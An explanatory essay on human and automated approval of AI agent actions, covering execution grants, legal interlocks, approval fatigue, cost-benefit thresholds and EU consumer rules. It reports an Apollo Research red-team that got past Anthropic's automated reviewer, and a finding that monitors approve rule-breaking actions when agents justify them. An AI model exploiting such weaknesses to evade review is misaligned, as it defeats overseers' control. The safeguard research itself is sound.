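Many existing tools lack these protections. The study examined ten software frameworks for building agents. Eight approval mechanisms could be tested for effect binding, and in four of these the action could change after approval. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol fix a payment's details well, but the protocol's sample approval screen could show two different payees under the same name.

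### The execution grant

An order can exactly match what a manager approved and still be out of date, because the company may have since lowered its spending limit or removed the seller from its approved list. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed an "execution grant", a single-use permission that works only if the conditions behind it, including a person's approval, still hold.

They illustrate it with a company that wants to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar:

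1. The company's request becomes a structured instruction. It names the account, the approved recipient and the maximum amount, and it is valid for 1,000 seconds.
2. The system prepares one complete payment, in this case 7,500 USDC to that recipient with a fee of at most 25. It cannot leave any detail to be filled in later.
3. A checking program applies two sets of rules. The basic rules allow at most 10,000 USDC and require an approved recipient and enough money in the account. The everyday rules can only add restrictions, such as a lower limit of 9,000 USDC and approval by the required people. The program refuses the payment if any evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
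4. If the payment passes, the system records the decision and its conditions in an "Execution Release Contract". Despite the name, this is a technical record and does not itself allow the payment.
5. The system issues a separate grant for this one payment.
6. When the agent tries to use the grant, the system checks the conditions again. It then makes the payment and marks the grant as used in a single step, so that nothing can change in between.

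If someone changes the recipient, the grant no longer matches the payment. If the approval expires or the company changes either set of rules, the system must make a new decision.

The researchers built a small version, which gave the expected result in all 34 tests of its decisions and all 15 tests of how it handled records and grants. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one payment. In another 100 trials, the researchers tried to cancel a grant and use it at the same time, and no payment went through after a cancellation.

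These tests covered one kind of transfer in a program the researchers wrote themselves, not a working payment service. Wu and colleagues also say the system cannot tell whether the structured instruction reflects what a person wanted. In the cartridge case, the system would reject the $50,000 order if the instruction contained the $5,000 limit, but the order could pass every check if an employee had entered $50,000 by mistake.

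The basic grant covers one exact action. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, an approver can also tick "allow similar" to permit later actions up to a fixed amount, though never to a new recipient. In one simulated attack, this option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

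### Giving approvals legal form

These systems can stop the company from sending an order its manager did not approve, but they do not by themselves change the company's legal position once an order has been sent. A proposal from November 2026 is meant to connect the technical approval to the law that applies between the two companies.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent and tying it to a legal person, such as the cartridge company. Contracts and other legal documents would include rules that software can apply. A control called the "legal interlock" would check each of the agent's actions against those rules before the action takes effect. It could allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a human, among other responses.

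A responsible person would make most decisions in advance by writing or approving these rules. The paper compares this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to treat the later trades as the investor's own, even though the investor does not review each one.

When the rules require human judgment, the responsible person would receive an exact description of the action and a record of who authorised the agent. If that person approves, the interlock would carry out only the described action and record the approver's name. If the agent sends too many requests, the system could narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver.

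The proposal's main legal advantage arises when a company withdraws its agent's permission to buy, but a seller does not know this and might still rely on the agent's apparent authority. The two companies could agree that a withdrawal counts as notice to the seller as soon as the system records it, and that the seller's system must check an agent's authority before accepting an order. A seller that accepted an order after a failed check would then struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the agent.

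In ending (f), the companies could go further and agree that an order binds the buyer only if it matches what the manager approved. The approval would then protect the buyer against the seller, but it would have to include the quantity.

A seller that has not agreed to such terms is a harder case. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would have to settle whether a recorded withdrawal counts as notice to outsiders. They also list testing the system in practice as an open question, and acknowledge that the system cannot make people review requests carefully.

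### How carefully people review

Most of the available evidence comes from programmers using coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

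Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

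Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as likely to catch these commands as any others, they would have refused about 16 of them. Blycha and colleagues point out that extra safeguards help most when they fail independently of one another.

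The experiment has important limits. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the experiment to support making its automated reviewer the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own projects were at risk. A technical command is also harder to understand than a purchase order, so a manager who sees "1,000 cartridges, $50,000" may well do better than 13.6%.

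Anthropic found a similar difference in real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These rates rely on an AI model's grading of the harm. Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

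Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. A 2025 study by Za and colleagues, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, found that AI monitors were more likely to approve actions that broke the rules when the agent offered a justification. An automated reviewer, like a manager, should therefore judge the order itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

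The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when a request is meaningful, although it may also mean that plans are more often wrong. The cartridge company could have its manager approve a purchasing plan instead of each web page the agent opens. But the final order may differ from the plan, so the ordering software should still check the order against the limits the manager approved.

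### Which actions should wait

If people pay less attention after many approval requests, the company should save its requests for the actions that matter most. It could select them by how much money is involved, how easily the action can be reversed, how it affects outsiders, or whether it legally commits the company.

The amount is the easiest criterion to apply, because software can compare a price with a limit. But an agent can cause large losses without spending anything, for example by emailing a supplier to end a valuable contract or by deleting the company's only copy of its invoices.

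Reversibility covers those cases better. It also lets the company skip review of a large order if the seller will take the goods back cheaply. However, the company may not know how easily it can undo an action until it tries, and cancelling an order can waste the supplier's time even if the company gets all its money back.

The criterion of effect on outsiders covers that wasted time, but alone it is too broad for a purchasing agent because almost every order affects a seller. Legal commitment alone is also too broad, since even a $20 order can create a contract. It is more useful for messages that look harmless, such as an email that promises to keep an offer open or rejects a delivery.

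The criteria work better together:

| Action | Amount | Can the company undo it? | Effect on outsiders | Legal commitment | Should it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | None | Nothing to undo | Very small | No | No |
| Ordering the usual 100 cartridges | $5,000 | Yes, for a fee | Small | Yes | Usually not |
| Ordering 1,000 cartridges that the seller will not take back | $50,000 | No | Larger | Yes | Yes |
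| Ending a supply contract by email | None | Only if the supplier agrees | Large | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting the only copy of the company's invoices | None | No | Possibly large | No | Yes |

The company should also consider how unusual an action is, because unusual actions are more likely to be mistakes. Kodathala and colleagues' system can request approval when the agent deals with a recipient for the first time, even if the amount is small.

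Asking for approval of fewer actions does not help if the company exempts the wrong ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes less careful with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and in 35% when it asked about every action. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but most of the remaining attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about fatigue, so the comparison matters more than the exact percentages.

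### What a review is worth

A simple calculation can help the company decide which orders to review. Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's orders are bad, a manager catches 60% of those, and each review costs $4 of the manager's time. These numbers are invented.

Reviewing an order then has a 0.3% chance of preventing a loss (0.5% × 60%). Multiplying this by the size of the loss gives the expected saving:

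| If the order is bad | Loss | Expected saving from review | Saving minus the $4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is left with 900 unwanted cartridges that it cannot return, use or resell | $45,000 | $135.00 | $131.00 |
| The company can return the goods for a fee | $300 | $0.90 | −$3.10 |
| The company has bought the wrong box of pens | $20 | $0.06 | −$3.94 |

Review is worthwhile for the first order but not for the other two. On these assumptions, it pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $1,333.

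The result depends heavily on how often the manager catches bad orders. If the manager caught only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the expected saving on the first order would fall to $30.60, and review would pay for itself only when the possible loss exceeded about $5,900. If the catch rate were 5%, as it was after 50 or more requests, the threshold would be $16,000. A company that has its manager review every box of pens may therefore lose more than the $4 per review, because the manager may also become worse at spotting the $45,000 mistake.

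The chance of a mistake matters too. Suppose 5% of orders at ten times the usual size are bad, instead of 0.5%. If returning the goods costs the company $300, reviewing such an order saves $9 on average, which is more than the review costs.

Reviewers can also refuse good orders. If the manager wrongly refuses 2% of them and each refusal costs the company $50 in delays, the average review costs about $1 more, and the threshold rises from $1,333 to about $1,665.

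A bad order may cost others money as well as the company. Suppose a bad order costs the company $300 to return and the seller $2,000 in wasted work. Review would save the two together an expected $6.90, but only $0.90 of that would go to the company. A company that considers only its own costs would skip a review that is worth doing. This is a good reason for the company to treat the effect on outsiders as a separate criterion, or for the seller to charge a cancellation fee that reflects its costs.

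### Caps, delays, returns and samples

The company has several alternatives to asking a manager about each order.

A spending cap is probably the best first step. A $5,000 cap in the ordering software would have stopped the cartridge order without anyone having to notice it. The company should also cap total spending over a period, since many small orders can add up to a large one. By default, Kodathala and colleagues' system requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. But a cap does not catch an order for the wrong goods at an acceptable price, and it can block a large order that the company needs.

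Another option is to notify the manager of each order, wait, say, an hour, and send it unless the manager objects. This takes less of the manager's time than approving every order, but it prevents a mistake only if the manager reads the notice in time. The delay should come before the agent sends the order, because the company may not be able to cancel once the seller has it. Delays suit office supplies better than a spare part for a machine that has stopped working.

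The company can also make mistakes cheaper by buying from sellers that accept returns. If it can send back the 900 extra cartridges for $300 instead of losing $45,000, reviewing each ordinary order is no longer worth $4. The seller will probably charge for accepting returns, through higher prices or a return fee, and returns do not help with actions such as deleting files.

Finally, a manager could check a sample of orders after the agent has sent them. Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a year, of which 50 are bad. Reviewing all of them would cost $40,000, while reviewing a random 5% would cost $2,000. But the sample would contain only two or three bad orders on average, and the manager would catch one or two of them, too late to stop them. Sampling is a poor way to prevent rare, expensive mistakes. It is better for finding repeated mistakes, such as confusing single cartridges with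 boxes of ten. It also cannot replace individual review where data-protection law requires meaningful human involvement in each decision.

The cartridge company could sensibly set firm spending caps, buy returnable goods where possible, and require a manager's approval for the few orders that are large, unusual or hard to undo.

### Stopping a consumer's contract before it is concluded

Consumers are less able than companies to set up such controls, so they depend on what the provider offers. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* would require providers to give consumers some control. The rules use "digital assistant" to mean an AI-driven system that helps a consumer make or carry out contracts. The institute published them in May 2025 as a model for legislators, and they are not law.

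According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to use a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. A confirmation model lets the assistant make a contract only after the consumer says yes, while an objection model lets it go ahead unless the consumer stops it.

Suppose a user asks her shopping agent for size 42 shoes and it finds a size 40 pair for $180. If she doesn't look at her phone, the purchase won't happen under a model that requires her confirmation, but it will go through under one that only lets her object. Confirmation protects her better when she is busy, but it may make her miss a good price. If she has to confirm every purchase, she may start approving them without reading, as users of coding agents do. Objection seems acceptable for cheap, returnable goods,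 while confirmation is better for expensive or unusual purchases.

The EU's order-button rule may also limit the objection model, because a consumer's silence is hard to treat as an explicit acknowledgement of the duty to pay. She might have given that acknowledgement when she set up the assistant, but she did not yet know what it would buy or for how much.

Articles 12 and 15 cover information that an approval screen may not show the user. They address conflicts of interest and require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. A supplier that earns a commission on the shoes a user is asked to approve would have such a conflict, and the user cannot take the commission into account without knowing about it.

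Under article 22 of the model rules (unrelated to article 22 of the GDPR), an assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's own if the assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this would be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission cautioned that some provisions might go too far and discourage innovation.

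The choice between confirmation and objection could affect how article 22 applies. If the user confirmed a screen that clearly stated "size 40", she could hardly call the purchase unexpected. If she failed to object, the shop could argue that she had a chance to stop the purchase, but she could answer that she never saw the notice. A shop that wants certainty would have good reason to prefer confirmation, even though it might lose some sales.
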